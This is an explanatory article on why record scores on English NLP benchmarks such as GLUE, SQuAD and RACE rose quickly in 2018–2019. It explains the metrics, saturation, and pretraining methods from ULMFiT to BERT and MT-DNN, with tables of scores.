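# The run of record results in natural language processing around 2019: what drove it and why it was hard to interpret

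## How language systems were tested, and what counted as a record

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Its systems translate texts, answer questions about them, sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Between 2018 and 2020, the best scores on the main English-language benchmarks rose very quickly. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a collection of nine tests in April 2018 and described solving it as beyond the methods of the time. Its best system scored 70.0 out of 100. By early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, slightly above the score of a group of people.

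Records were set often in 2019, and observers had trouble telling the important ones from the rest, partly because the word "record" is easy to misread. A record is the best score so far on a test, so "a new record every month" does not mean that a new test was solved every month.

### Tasks, datasets and hidden answers

In this field, a task is a type of problem with a defined input and output. In textual entailment, also known as natural language inference, the input is two pieces of text, A and B, and the system has to decide whether A implies B. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which text A reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44, and text B reads "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The right answer is no, because nothing in A implies an accident, though someone who remembers the riding fall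 that paralysed Reeve may be tempted to answer yes. Many datasets use three labels (entailment, contradiction, neutral), as *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) explains, and under that scheme the Reeve item would be neutral.

A dataset is a collection of such items with their correct answers. Its makers split it into parts. The system learns from the training set, which in GLUE ranges from 634 to 393,000 examples. Researchers check their work and adjust settings on a development set. The test set is used last, and on the better benchmarks its answers stay hidden. To get a GLUE score, a team ran its system on the test questions and uploaded the outputs to a website, which marked them. The site accepted only two submissions a day from each user, because a team with unlimited tries could slowly fit its system to the hidden answers. The secrecy was only partial, since Wang and colleagues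 assembled GLUE from existing datasets and only four of the nine had privately held test data.

The systems that set the records were neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Text enters as lists of numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The last layer produces the answer, such as a probability that A implies B.

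Those weights, together with a few similar adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. Training changes them gradually so that the outputs come closer to the correct ones. What the network can do with language depends on the values of its parameters, not on grammar rules written by people. Researchers usually measure a network's size by its number of parameters.

Most of the record-setting networks of 2018 and 2019 were Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues first tried on translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Many earlier networks processed a text in order, so each step had to wait for the one before. A Transformer relates every word directly to the others through an operation called attention, which computes how much weight the other words should have and combines the numbers that represent them accordingly. Attention alone would discard word order,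 so the design adds a code for each word's position, as *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) explains. Because a Transformer doesn't have to process words one after another, a team can spread the work over many processors and finish sooner. This speed mattered a great deal once researchers began pretraining networks, which means training them on masses of unlabelled text before any particular task.

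### From answers to a score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. It means little unless compared with the score a system could get by guessing. Random guessing gets about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, and always giving the more common answer does better than that on an unbalanced one. The highest achievable score can also be uncertain. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, point out that even the best possible system may not reach 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

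Accuracy works less well when the answer is a phrase. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), the system has to pick out a stretch of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) scores these answers in two ways. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers people gave. F1 gives partial credit to answers that partly overlap with a reference answer.

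Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system's answer is "monsoon trough". Exact match gives zero. For F1, first drop the article "the", which leaves four words in the reference and two in the system's answer. Both of the system's words occur in the reference, so its precision (the share of its words that are right) is 2/2 = 1. Its recall (the share of the reference words that it found) is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

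F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually times 100.

In the monsoon pair, two people disagreed about how much of the phrase to include. Such disagreements are the main reason people scored only 77.0 on exact match but 86.8 on F1 in the 2016 paper. A headline that gives a SQuAD score without naming the metric can therefore mislead readers by nearly ten points.

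### Four benchmarks

SQuAD 1.1 contains about 108,000 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote the questions, and each answer appears in the accompanying paragraph, so a system could simply pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions whose paragraphs contain a plausible answer but not a correct one. A system gets credit on these questions only by abstaining. The best system tested scored 85.8 F1 on version 1.1 but 66.3 on version 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would score 48.9.

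RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% accuracy. The best system in the paper got 44.1%.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) averages a system's scores on nine tasks, which use single sentences or pairs of sentences, into one overall score. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight tasks that were harder for the systems of the day, some using whole paragraphs, and averaged the scores in the same way. When SuperGLUE launched, people scored 89.8 on it, and BERT, the Google system that had set the GLUE record in autumn 2018, scored 69.0.

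### How GLUE turned nine tasks into one number

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the task scores. If a task has two metrics, the site averages those first. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) published results by task for people and for the leading system as of 24 May 2019, a variant of BERT. The table below combines each pair of metrics into one figure.

| Task | What the system must judge | Test items | People | Leading system |
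|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 1,000 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 1,800 | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 1,700 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 1,400 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Are two Quora questions equivalent? | 391,000 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | Entailment, three labels | 20,000 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
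| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 5,400 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 3,000 | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | Entailment that turns on what a pronoun refers to | 146 | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | | **87.1** | **83.9** |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. CoLA and STS-B use correlation coefficients, on which zero means no better than uninformed guessing, and the two QNLI scores come from slightly different versions of the task. The average does not adjust for these differences. It is the sum of the last column, about 755, divided by nine, or 83.9.

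A ten-point gain on any one of GLUE's nine tasks raises the average by about 1.1 points, whether the task has 391,000 test items or 146. On WNLI, the smallest task, thirteen more right answers raise the task score by about nine points and the GLUE average by one. In May 2019 no system on the leaderboard scored above 65.1 on WNLI, which a program can get by always giving the more common answer. By July the best score was 90.4, helped by extra training examples that researchers had generated using a rule of thumb. That gain adds 2.8 points to the GLUE average, nearly as much as the 3.2 by which the leading system had trailed people in May. Because those 2.8 points came from a single task, they are not evidence of a broad improvement in handling English.

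### Records, human parity and saturation

The state of the art (SOTA) on a benchmark is the best score reported so far, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. A record is any new state of the art, however small the margin or few the competitors. Ott and colleagues counted 1,318 language benchmarks with at least one result on Papers With Code, a large repository of such scores. Only 661 had results from three or more points in time. On many of the rest, holding the record probably meant little more than having reported a score.

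The human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got under stated conditions; for GLUE, these were crowdworkers with brief training. Headroom is the distance from the best system's score to either that baseline or the highest attainable score. On RACE, crowdworkers got 73.3%, while Lai and colleagues put the ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions they judged to be unambiguous and to have a correct answer. The headroom in 2017 was therefore 29 points when measured to the crowdworkers' score and 50 when measured to the ceiling.

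A record score can be above or below the human baseline. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported new records on eleven tasks. On GLUE their system scored 80.5, a gain of 7.7 points but still 6.6 below the human score that Nangia and Bowman later measured. On SQuAD 2.0 it gained 5.1 points to reach 83.1 F1, also below the human score. On SQuAD 1.1 it reached 93.2 F1, above the human score of 91.2 (the 86.8 mentioned earlier is for version 1.0 of the dataset). The previous best system, 1.5 points lower, had also beaten the human score.

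Passing the human baseline is often described as reaching human parity, but when the score is an average, a system can pass the baseline without beating people on every task. In July 2019, the leading GLUE system averaged 88.4 against a human baseline of 87.1, but was ahead of people on four of the nine tasks.

Saturation is the point at which a benchmark has too little headroom left to separate better systems from worse ones. It is tempting to equate this with human parity, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it without any reference to people. On their definition a benchmark is saturated when the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are also close to the benchmark's ceiling. To measure this they take the gap between first and fifth place and divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that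 chance would produce on a test of that length. With R for the result, their index is

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five systems' scores span half a standard error, S is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If they span two standard errors, S is 0.02.

Some details of the index are debatable. To keep very large tests from dominating, it by default treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which widens the margin of error tenfold. It also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test would count as saturated if five systems were bunched together at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call it stagnation when scores bunch well below the true ceiling. A better method may later spread such scores out. Ott and colleagues add that scores sometimes stop rising because researchers lose interest in a benchmark.

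It seems right to distinguish saturation from human parity. SQuAD 1.1 could still measure BERT's improvement even though the previous record already exceeded the human score. A benchmark can also stop being informative before any system reaches the human level, if the leading systems have nearly the same score.

On GLUE these events came close together, which may be one reason people treat them as one. BERT set its record in October 2018, and by early July 2019 the best score was above the human baseline. In the paper reporting that result, GLUE's makers wrote that the benchmark was no longer suitable for measuring progress. Researchers can still set records on such a benchmark, but Ott and colleagues suggest that doing so may be worse than abandoning it, because the remaining gains come increasingly from fitting systems to the peculiarities of one dataset.

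## 2018: pretraining starts to work for language

Before 2018, most teams started a new language system with ready-made word vectors and trained everything else from scratch. Each word in the vocabulary had one vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The two dominant methods for producing these vectors were word2vec, which researchers at Google published in 2013, and GloVe, which came from Stanford a year later. Both use large amounts of unlabelled text and give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Word2vec trains a very small network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. Researchers then keep the vectors and discard the predictions.

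Sebastian Ruder, who helped to create one of the methods that replaced this routine, described it in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), an online essay in The Gradient. The word vectors filled the first layer of a neural network. The other layers started from random values and learned from the labelled examples of one task. Researchers also designed those layers separately for each kind of task, such as entailment or answering questions about a paragraph. Word vectors raised scores by two or three percentage points on most tasks with little labelled data, but the network still had to learn from the task's own examples how words combine, what pronouns refer to and how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence.

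### Why one vector per word loses information

The noun "play" can mean a move in a baseball game or a work for the stage. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the words whose GloVe vectors are closest to that of "play". The list includes "playing", "games", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", but nothing related to the theatre.

Suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for sport and one for theatre, and nine in ten uses of "play" in the training text were about sport. The word's single vector would end up near (0.9, 0.1). In a sentence about Broadway, the network would start with a vector for "play" that mostly reflects sport, and its later layers would have to correct this using the surrounding words. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* traces the problem to the design of these methods.

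That book (2021) points out that word2vec and GloVe learn exactly one representation per word, so they cannot capture how a word's meaning changes with the surrounding text.

The methods of 2018 got around this with language models. A language model estimates how probable a text is, usually by predicting each word from the words before it:

p(my dog barks) = p(my) × p(dog | my) × p(barks | my dog)

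The last factor is the probability of "barks" after "my dog". Training adjusts the network so that it gives real text higher probabilities. Ruder gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". To predict "delicious", a network must have learned which adjectives go with food and that "but" signals a contrast. The right answer is the next word in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

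In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google tried pretraining a language model and then reusing it, but their method needed millions of documents from the task's own domain to do well. Four systems released between January and October 2018 made this approach work much more widely.

### ULMFiT: fine-tuning without forgetting

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that fine-tuning language models was a sound idea held back by poor training technique. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task. Careless fine-tuning erases much of what the model learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

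Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, starts with a language model pretrained on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. The network is a three-layer LSTM, an older design than the Transformer. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Howard and Ruder then continued the same next-word training on the text of the task, such as film reviews, without using the labels. Finally, they added two new layers on top and trained the network to output a label.

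Gradual unfreezing was one of the two main ways they protected the pretrained layers during this last step. They first trained only the top of the network and kept the rest fixed. After each pass through the data, they began training the next layer down as well, until the whole network was training. They reasoned that lower layers hold the most general information, so they should change last.

They also gave each layer its own learning rate. In ordinary training, each step changes the weights by this rule:

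new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient shows how the error responds to small changes in the weights, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves them. Howard and Ruder divided the rate by 2.6 for each layer further down. If the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the one below has about 0.0038 and the next about 0.0015. During training, they also raised all the rates over a short period and then lowered them over a long one.

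The layer-specific learning rates seem to have reduced errors more than the gradual unfreezing did. On held-out film reviews, training all layers at once with a single rate gave an error rate of 6.87%. Gradual unfreezing alone lowered this to 6.37%, and layer-specific rates alone lowered it to 5.57%. The full combination reached 5.00%.

| Dataset | What the system must judge | Training examples | Previous best error | ULMFiT error | Reduction |
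|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 25,000 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 22% |
| AG | News topic, four options | 120,000 | 6.57% | 5.01% | 23.7% |
| Yelp-bi | Is the business review positive? | 560,000 | 2.64% | 2.16% | 18.2% |
| TREC-6 | Type of question, six options | 5,500 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| DBpedia | Encyclopedia topic, 14 options | 560,000 | 0.84% | 0.80% | 4.8% |
| Yelp-full | Review rating, five options | 650,000 | 30.58% | 29.98% | 2.0% |

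Howard and Ruder write in their abstract that the reduction was 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but by their own figures it was in that range on three of the six. The TREC-6 test has only 500 questions, so the gain there amounts to one or two more right answers, and they acknowledge that it is not statistically significant. The IMDb record came from combining the predictions of two trained models (an ensemble), one reading forwards and one backwards. A single model had an error rate of 5.3%, a reduction of about 10%.

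ULMFiT's most striking result was how few labelled examples it needed. Given 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. Without the unlabelled reviews, the advantage was tenfold, and on the AG news topics it was twentyfold. Even these smaller figures mattered in practice, since labels cost money and unlabelled text is nearly free.

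### ELMo: a new vector for each sentence

In February 2018, Peters and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took a more conservative route, keeping the separate network for each task but giving it better word vectors. ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) computes a word's vector from the whole sentence around it. A word that occurs in ten sentences therefore gets ten different vectors, as *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains in a passage added after ELMo's release.

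ELMo contains two LSTM language models, pretrained on about 30 million sentences. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other from the words after it. Each has two layers. For every word in a sentence, this yields three vectors: h₀, which ignores context, and h₁ and h₂, which join the outputs of the two models at each layer. ELMo combines them:

ELMo vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

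The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, and γ scales the weighted sum. The task network learns these four numbers from its labelled examples, while the language models stay frozen. Peters and colleagues joined the ELMo vector to the ordinary word vector and passed the combined vector to the task network.

Learning the mixture makes sense because the layers hold different information. The first layer was slightly better for identifying parts of speech, and the second for distinguishing the senses of a word. The context-dependent vectors separated two meanings of "play", for example. The closest match for a sentence about a baseball player's "spectacular play" was another sentence about skill at the game, while the closest match for a sentence about a Broadway play was one about actors with roles in a successful play.

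Adding ELMo set new records on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. On SQuAD, it raised their own system's score by 4.7 points, from 81.1 to 85.8 F1, but the best earlier single model had scored 84.4, so the record rose by only 1.4 points. On SNLI, a large entailment dataset, the record rose from 88.6% to 88.7%. The new system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 points across five runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance choices in training), so the record is weak evidence that it was better than the previous best. Stronger evidence for ELMo is that it improved six quite different networks, reducing their errors by between 6% and 25%.

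ELMo also reduced the amount of labelled data a system needed. In semantic role labelling, where a system works out who did what to whom, a network with ELMo did about as well when trained on 1% of the data as a network without it did when trained on 10%.

### GPT: one Transformer for every task

In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI combined ULMFiT's approach with the newer Transformer design in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 12-layer Transformer, later known as GPT, to predict each word from the words before it, using the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books because long stretches of continuous text let a model learn connections between distant sentences. ELMo's training text was of similar size, but its sentences were in random order.

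Radford and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network for each task, adding only an output layer and a few markers. To avoid designing a new architecture for each task, they rewrote its input as one continuous sequence. For entailment, they joined the two texts with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they made one sequence per option, each containing the passage, the question and that option, and compared the resulting scores. To judge how similar two sentences are, they ran the network on both orders and added the results, since the pair has no natural order.

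This single design beat the previous best result on nine of twelve datasets, and many of those earlier results came from networks built for the task. On RACE, the exam questions for Chinese pupils, it scored 59.0%, against 53.3% for an ensemble of nine models. On the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, it raised the best result from 77.6% to 86.5%. It did worse than earlier systems on one sentiment dataset and on two of the smaller GLUE tasks. On one of those two, RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, it scored 56.0%, against 61.7% for an earlier system.

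Radford and colleagues also found that pretraining contributed more to the results than the Transformer design did. Without pretraining, the same model's average over eight GLUE tasks fell by about 15 points, from 74.7 to 59.9. With pretraining but an LSTM in place of the Transformer, it fell by 5.6 points, to 69.1. The gains from pretraining varied widely by task. Pretraining raised the score on STS-B, which measures sentence similarity, from 30.9 to 82.0, but made a difference of only about two points on RTE.

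### BERT: predicting words from both sides

GPT reads from left to right, so it processes each word without information about the words that follow. ELMo uses both directions, but with two separate models whose outputs are combined only at the end. Devlin and colleagues, at Google, wanted every layer to use the words on both sides at once. An ordinary language model can't do this, because when information flows in both directions through several layers, the model receives information about the very word it has to predict, and the task becomes trivial.

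Their solution in BERT was to hide some words and predict only those. Before pretraining on a passage, a program picks 15% of its tokens (words or parts of words) at random. Take their example sentence, "my dog is hairy", and suppose that the program picks "hairy". One of three things then happens:

- With 80% probability, a marker that stands for a blank replaces the word, so the network receives "my dog is" followed by a blank.
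- With 10% probability, a random word replaces it, giving for example "my dog is apple".
- With 10% probability, the word stays as it is.

In every case the network has to predict "hairy". It outputs a probability for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the training error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right token. The error is about 3.9 if "hairy" gets a probability of 0.02, and about 0.7 if it gets 0.5. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, the program would pick about 150 and, of those, blank out 120, replace 15 with random tokens and leave 15 unchanged.

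Devlin and colleagues used the mixture because the blank marker never appears in a real task. If the program always used it, the network might learn to build good representations only where it sees a blank. Since any word might be a substitute, the network has to keep useful information about all of them. The exact proportions made little difference to fine-tuned accuracy, which on MNLI, GLUE's large entailment task, was 84.3% with blanks every time and 84.2% with the mixture. The mixture helped more when they froze BERT and used its outputs as fixed vectors, as ELMo does.

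BERT was also pretrained on next-sentence prediction, in which the network receives two stretches of text and must predict whether the second followed the first in the original document. In half the examples it did, as when "the man went to the store" comes before a sentence about him buying milk. In the rest, the second stretch was picked at random, such as a sentence about penguins being flightless birds. This was meant to help with tasks that compare two texts. Removing it lowered scores by 3.5 points on QNLI, which tests whether a system can tell if a sentence answers a question, and by about half a point each on MNLI and SQuAD. Later researchers disputed its value, and some successors to BERT dropped it.

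To use BERT on a task, Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer. Every input begins with a special marker, and the network's last layer produces a vector C for it, which summarises the input. For a task with K labels, the new layer is a table of weights W with K rows, and the probabilities of the labels are

softmax(CWᵀ)

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the larger version of BERT, C has 1,024 numbers, so a three-label entailment task needs only 3,072 new weights, compared with 340 million pretrained parameters. For SQuAD, the new layer learns one vector for the start of an answer and one for its end, and the system picks the stretch of text with the highest combined score. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, old and new, and took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any result in the paper.

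The benefit of reading in both directions depended on the task. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT to allow a comparison, and it averaged 79.6 on GLUE without WNLI, the small pronoun task, where GPT averaged 75.1. But BERT had been trained on Wikipedia as well as books, about 3.3 billion words in all and four times as many as GPT. A fairer test was their own left-to-right version, trained on the same text. With next-sentence prediction removed from both, the two-way model scored 87.9 F1 on SQuAD and the left-to-right model 77.8. Adding an LSTM that could read the whole paragraph raised the left-to-right score to 84.9. On film reviews, the two-way and left-to-right models differed by only half a point. This is roughly what one would expect, because marking where an answer starts depends on the words that follow, whereas a favourable review is usually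 recognisable from either direction.

The larger BERT model set eleven records in October 2018, including one on SWAG, a new test of common sense. Some of its other results were less impressive. The SQuAD 1.1 record of 93.2 F1 came from an ensemble of seven models with extra training on another question dataset. A single model with that extra training scored 91.8, just above the previous ensemble record of 91.7. On recognising names in news text, BERT scored 92.8 F1, below the existing best of 93.1. Researchers at Facebook found in 2019 that BERT was undertrained, so Google had not got the most out of the design.

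*On the comparability of pre-trained language models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) describes how these systems differ in size and training text. The table also shows how each one uses the pretrained network.

| System | Network and direction | Parameters | Pretraining text | What happens on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | LSTM, one direction at a time | 33 million | 103 million words | The whole network trains, layer by layer |
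| ELMo | Two LSTMs, one in each direction | Depends on the task network | About 830 million words | The language models stay frozen and feed a task network |
| GPT | Transformer, left to right | 117 million | Over 7,000 books | The whole network trains |
| BERT (larger version) | Transformer, both directions at once | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | The whole network trains |

They also collected BERT's results on the datasets that Howard and Ruder had used. BERT had about ten times as many parameters as ULMFiT and was trained on 72 times as much text, but beat it by only 0.09 percentage points on IMDb and 0.66 on Yelp-full. ULMFiT already got 95.4% on IMDb, which left little to gain. Results on these datasets barely improved between January and October 2018, while GLUE scores made their largest jump up to then.

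### GLUE's first scores

GLUE suited these methods well because Wang and colleagues had included tasks with few training examples, expecting systems without pretraining to fall behind. Even so, after testing several systems with ELMo, they described solving GLUE as beyond the methods of the day.

This judgement was fair for the systems tested. On RTE, which has two labels, none got more than 60%. On a separate set of hand-written entailment examples, the best system scored 28 on a scale where six language researchers averaged 80. But the judgement went out of date within months.

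The SuperGLUE paper (Wang et al., 2019) gives four figures for this period. Figures in other papers differ slightly, mostly because those papers describe different systems or average the tasks differently.

| System | Score in the SuperGLUE paper | Figures elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline with word vectors only | 63.7 | 63.9 in the GLUE paper |
| System with ELMo | 66.5 | 70.0 when trained on all nine tasks together |
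| GPT | 72.8 | 75.1 without WNLI |
| BERT | 80.2 | 80.5 on the official leaderboard; 82.1 without WNLI |

The system that scored 63.7 used pretrained word vectors but no pretraining above the level of single words. ELMo scored 66.5 with a separate model for each task. When the GLUE team trained one model on all the tasks together, ELMo's score rose to 70.0, which Nangia and Bowman call the score at launch. GPT's gain is therefore 6.3 points over the separate ELMo models or 2.8 over the joint one. The 6.3-point gain compares more similar setups, because GPT also had a separate fine-tuned model for each task, but the 2.8-point gain better measures how far the record moved.

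For BERT, 80.5 is the official average over all nine tasks. The 82.1 figure leaves out WNLI, on which BERT's submission always gave the more common answer. It also counts the two halves of MNLI separately and uses only one metric for tasks that have two. Neither paper explains why the SuperGLUE figure is 80.2. GLUE's makers replaced the QNLI dataset with a corrected version at some point, which may account for small differences like this. BERT led GPT by at least seven points on any of these scorings.

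### The comparison with ImageNet

Ruder published his essay before BERT appeared, so he based it only on ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT. He compared them with a turning point in computer vision. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2012 a neural network won its annual contest by a wide margin. Researchers then noticed that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other tasks, such as locating objects or estimating a person's pose. By 2018 hardly anyone in computer vision trained a network from scratch.

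In a network trained on photographs, the lower layers respond to edges and the higher layers to shapes and whole objects. Ruder compared starting with word vectors to starting with a vision network that can detect edges but still has to learn the rest. In this comparison, a pretrained language model supplies the higher layers as well. He thought it very likely that within a year people would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors.

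Ruder himself named some of the analogy's limits. He called predicting words only a stand-in for understanding language, and he doubted that a model could learn most common-sense knowledge from text alone. But a language model can learn from any text, without the labels that people had to add to ImageNet's photographs, so its training data can grow much further. Ruder was not a neutral observer, since he had helped create ULMFiT, but BERT's results a few months later fitted his argument well.

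### Why one model could raise many scores

Pretraining can help with many tasks at once because they require most of the same knowledge of language. A system that judges entailment and one that answers questions both have to deal with grammar, word senses and references from one sentence to another. Before 2018, each system had to learn most of this from its own labelled examples. With GPT or BERT, nearly all the parameters are already trained, and training on labelled examples only has to adapt them to the task. Any improvement in pretraining can then improve results on every task for which the model is adapted.

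Radford and colleagues had some direct evidence for this. They copied different numbers of pretrained layers into a new network and found that each additional layer helped, with a total gain of up to nine points on MNLI when they copied them all. So the benefit did not come from the word vectors alone. They also tried GPT on tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". These improvised methods kept improving as pretraining went on. They suggested that a model gets better at predicting text partly by learning to do the tasks that benchmarks test.

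The Gradient essay gives a more theoretical version of the argument. Predicting the next word amounts to thousands of small classification tasks, one for each word in the vocabulary. Earlier work on learning many tasks at once suggests that what helps on enough of them will probably help on new tasks of the same kind. Ruder admitted that this was far from a full theory and that researchers still didn't understand well why pretrained models transfer so well in either vision or language.

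Because of this sharing, the eleven records BERT set in October 2018 were closer to one advance that showed up on eleven tests. All eleven results came from the same pretraining method. They covered eight GLUE tasks, two versions of SQuAD, and SWAG. One of the GLUE tasks, QNLI, consists of reworked SQuAD questions, and two others test entailment.

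## 2019, record by record: how often did they really fall?

The GLUE score to beat in 2019 was 80.5, which BERT had reached in October 2018. Google had published the trained network, so other teams could start from it instead of pretraining their own. By the end of September 2019, the record was 89.4. There were at least seven new records between those two scores, and possibly eleven.

The count is uncertain because a leaderboard is a web page that changes with every submission. Most of the dates below come from copies printed in papers. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the GLUE standings of 25 February, and *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), by the same Microsoft team, gives those of 1 April. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) gives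 the standings of 25 July, and *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives those from September. A copy shows only that a system had reached its score by that date, possibly weeks earlier.

| Benchmark | Date in 2019 | System | Organisation | Score | Previous best | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | By 25 February | MT-DNN | Microsoft | 82.7 | 80.5 | Single |
| GLUE | By 1 April | Snorkel MeTaL | Stanford | 83.2 | 82.7 | Ensemble |
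| GLUE | By 1 April | ALICE | Alibaba | 83.3 | 83.2 | Undisclosed |
| GLUE | 1 April | MT-DNN, distilled | Microsoft | 83.7 | 83.3 | Single |
| GLUE | By 24 May | MT-DNN, later variant | Microsoft | 83.9 | 83.7 | Not stated |
| GLUE | By early July | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 | 83.9, or up to 87.6 | Ensemble |
| GLUE | By 25 July | RoBERTa | Facebook | 88.5 | 88.4 | Ensemble |
| GLUE | By 16 September | RoBERTa with FreeLB | Microsoft and Maryland | 88.8 | 88.5 | Ensemble |
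| GLUE | September | ALBERT | Google and TTI Chicago | 89.4 | 88.8 | Ensemble |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | By 25 July | XLNet + SG-Net Verifier | Shanghai Jiao Tong | 89.9 | 89.1 (single models) | Single |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | By 23 September | XLNet + DAAF + Verifier | Ping An | 90.9 | 90.7 | Ensemble |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | September | ALBERT | Google and TTI Chicago | 92.2 | 90.9 | Ensemble |
| RACE (accuracy) | First half of the year | BERT + DCMN | Shanghai Jiao Tong | 74.1 | 72.0 | Ensemble |
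| RACE (accuracy) | June | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 81.7 | 74.1 | Single |
| RACE (accuracy) | July | RoBERTa | Facebook | 83.2 | 81.7 | Single |
| RACE (accuracy) | By 23 September | DCMN+ | Shanghai Jiao Tong | 84.1 | 83.2 | Ensemble |
| RACE (accuracy) | September | ALBERT | Google and TTI Chicago | 89.4 | 84.1 | Ensemble |

The order of the two systems just before 1 April is a guess based on their scores. If ALICE came first, Snorkel MeTaL never held the record. The gap between 24 May and early July is more important, because the July standings also list a new version of ALICE at 86.3 and an ensemble version of MT-DNN at 87.6. Either or both may have led before XLNet, so the record rose from 83.9 to 88.4 in one, two or three steps.

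The table has no GLUE rows after September, but Google, Microsoft and Baidu each raised the record by a few tenths of a point that autumn, and it ended the year just above 90. The table also omits the early months of SQuAD 2.0. The ALBERT paper gives BERT's test score on that benchmark as 89.1, which is identical to XLNet's and looks like a copying error. The leaderboard had BERT at 83.1.

### MT-DNN: one network for several tasks

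MT-DNN kept BERT's network and changed the fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of BERT on all nine GLUE tasks, with a small output layer for each task, whereas Devlin and colleagues had fine-tuned a separate copy for each. Each training step used a small batch of examples from one task to adjust both the shared network and that task's output layer, and the task could change from step to step. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the jointly trained network on each task separately, which raised the GLUE score from 81.7 to 82.7.

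Small tasks gain most from multi-task training because the model can apply what it learns from larger ones. MT-DNN, which also trained on the much larger entailment task MNLI, scored 81.4% on RTE, compared with BERT's 70.1%. RTE alone accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.2 points by which MT-DNN beat BERT's average.

Liu and colleagues also changed the format of one task, QNLI. BERT classified each pair of question and sentence separately, while MT-DNN compared the candidate sentences for a question and picked the best. On the original version of the dataset, a network with this change but no joint training scored 96.1% on the development set, against 90.5% for BERT. The leading systems of July, including Facebook's RoBERTa, used a similar method. The RoBERTa paper acknowledges that it "significantly simplifies the task" and means the scores can't be compared directly with BERT's.

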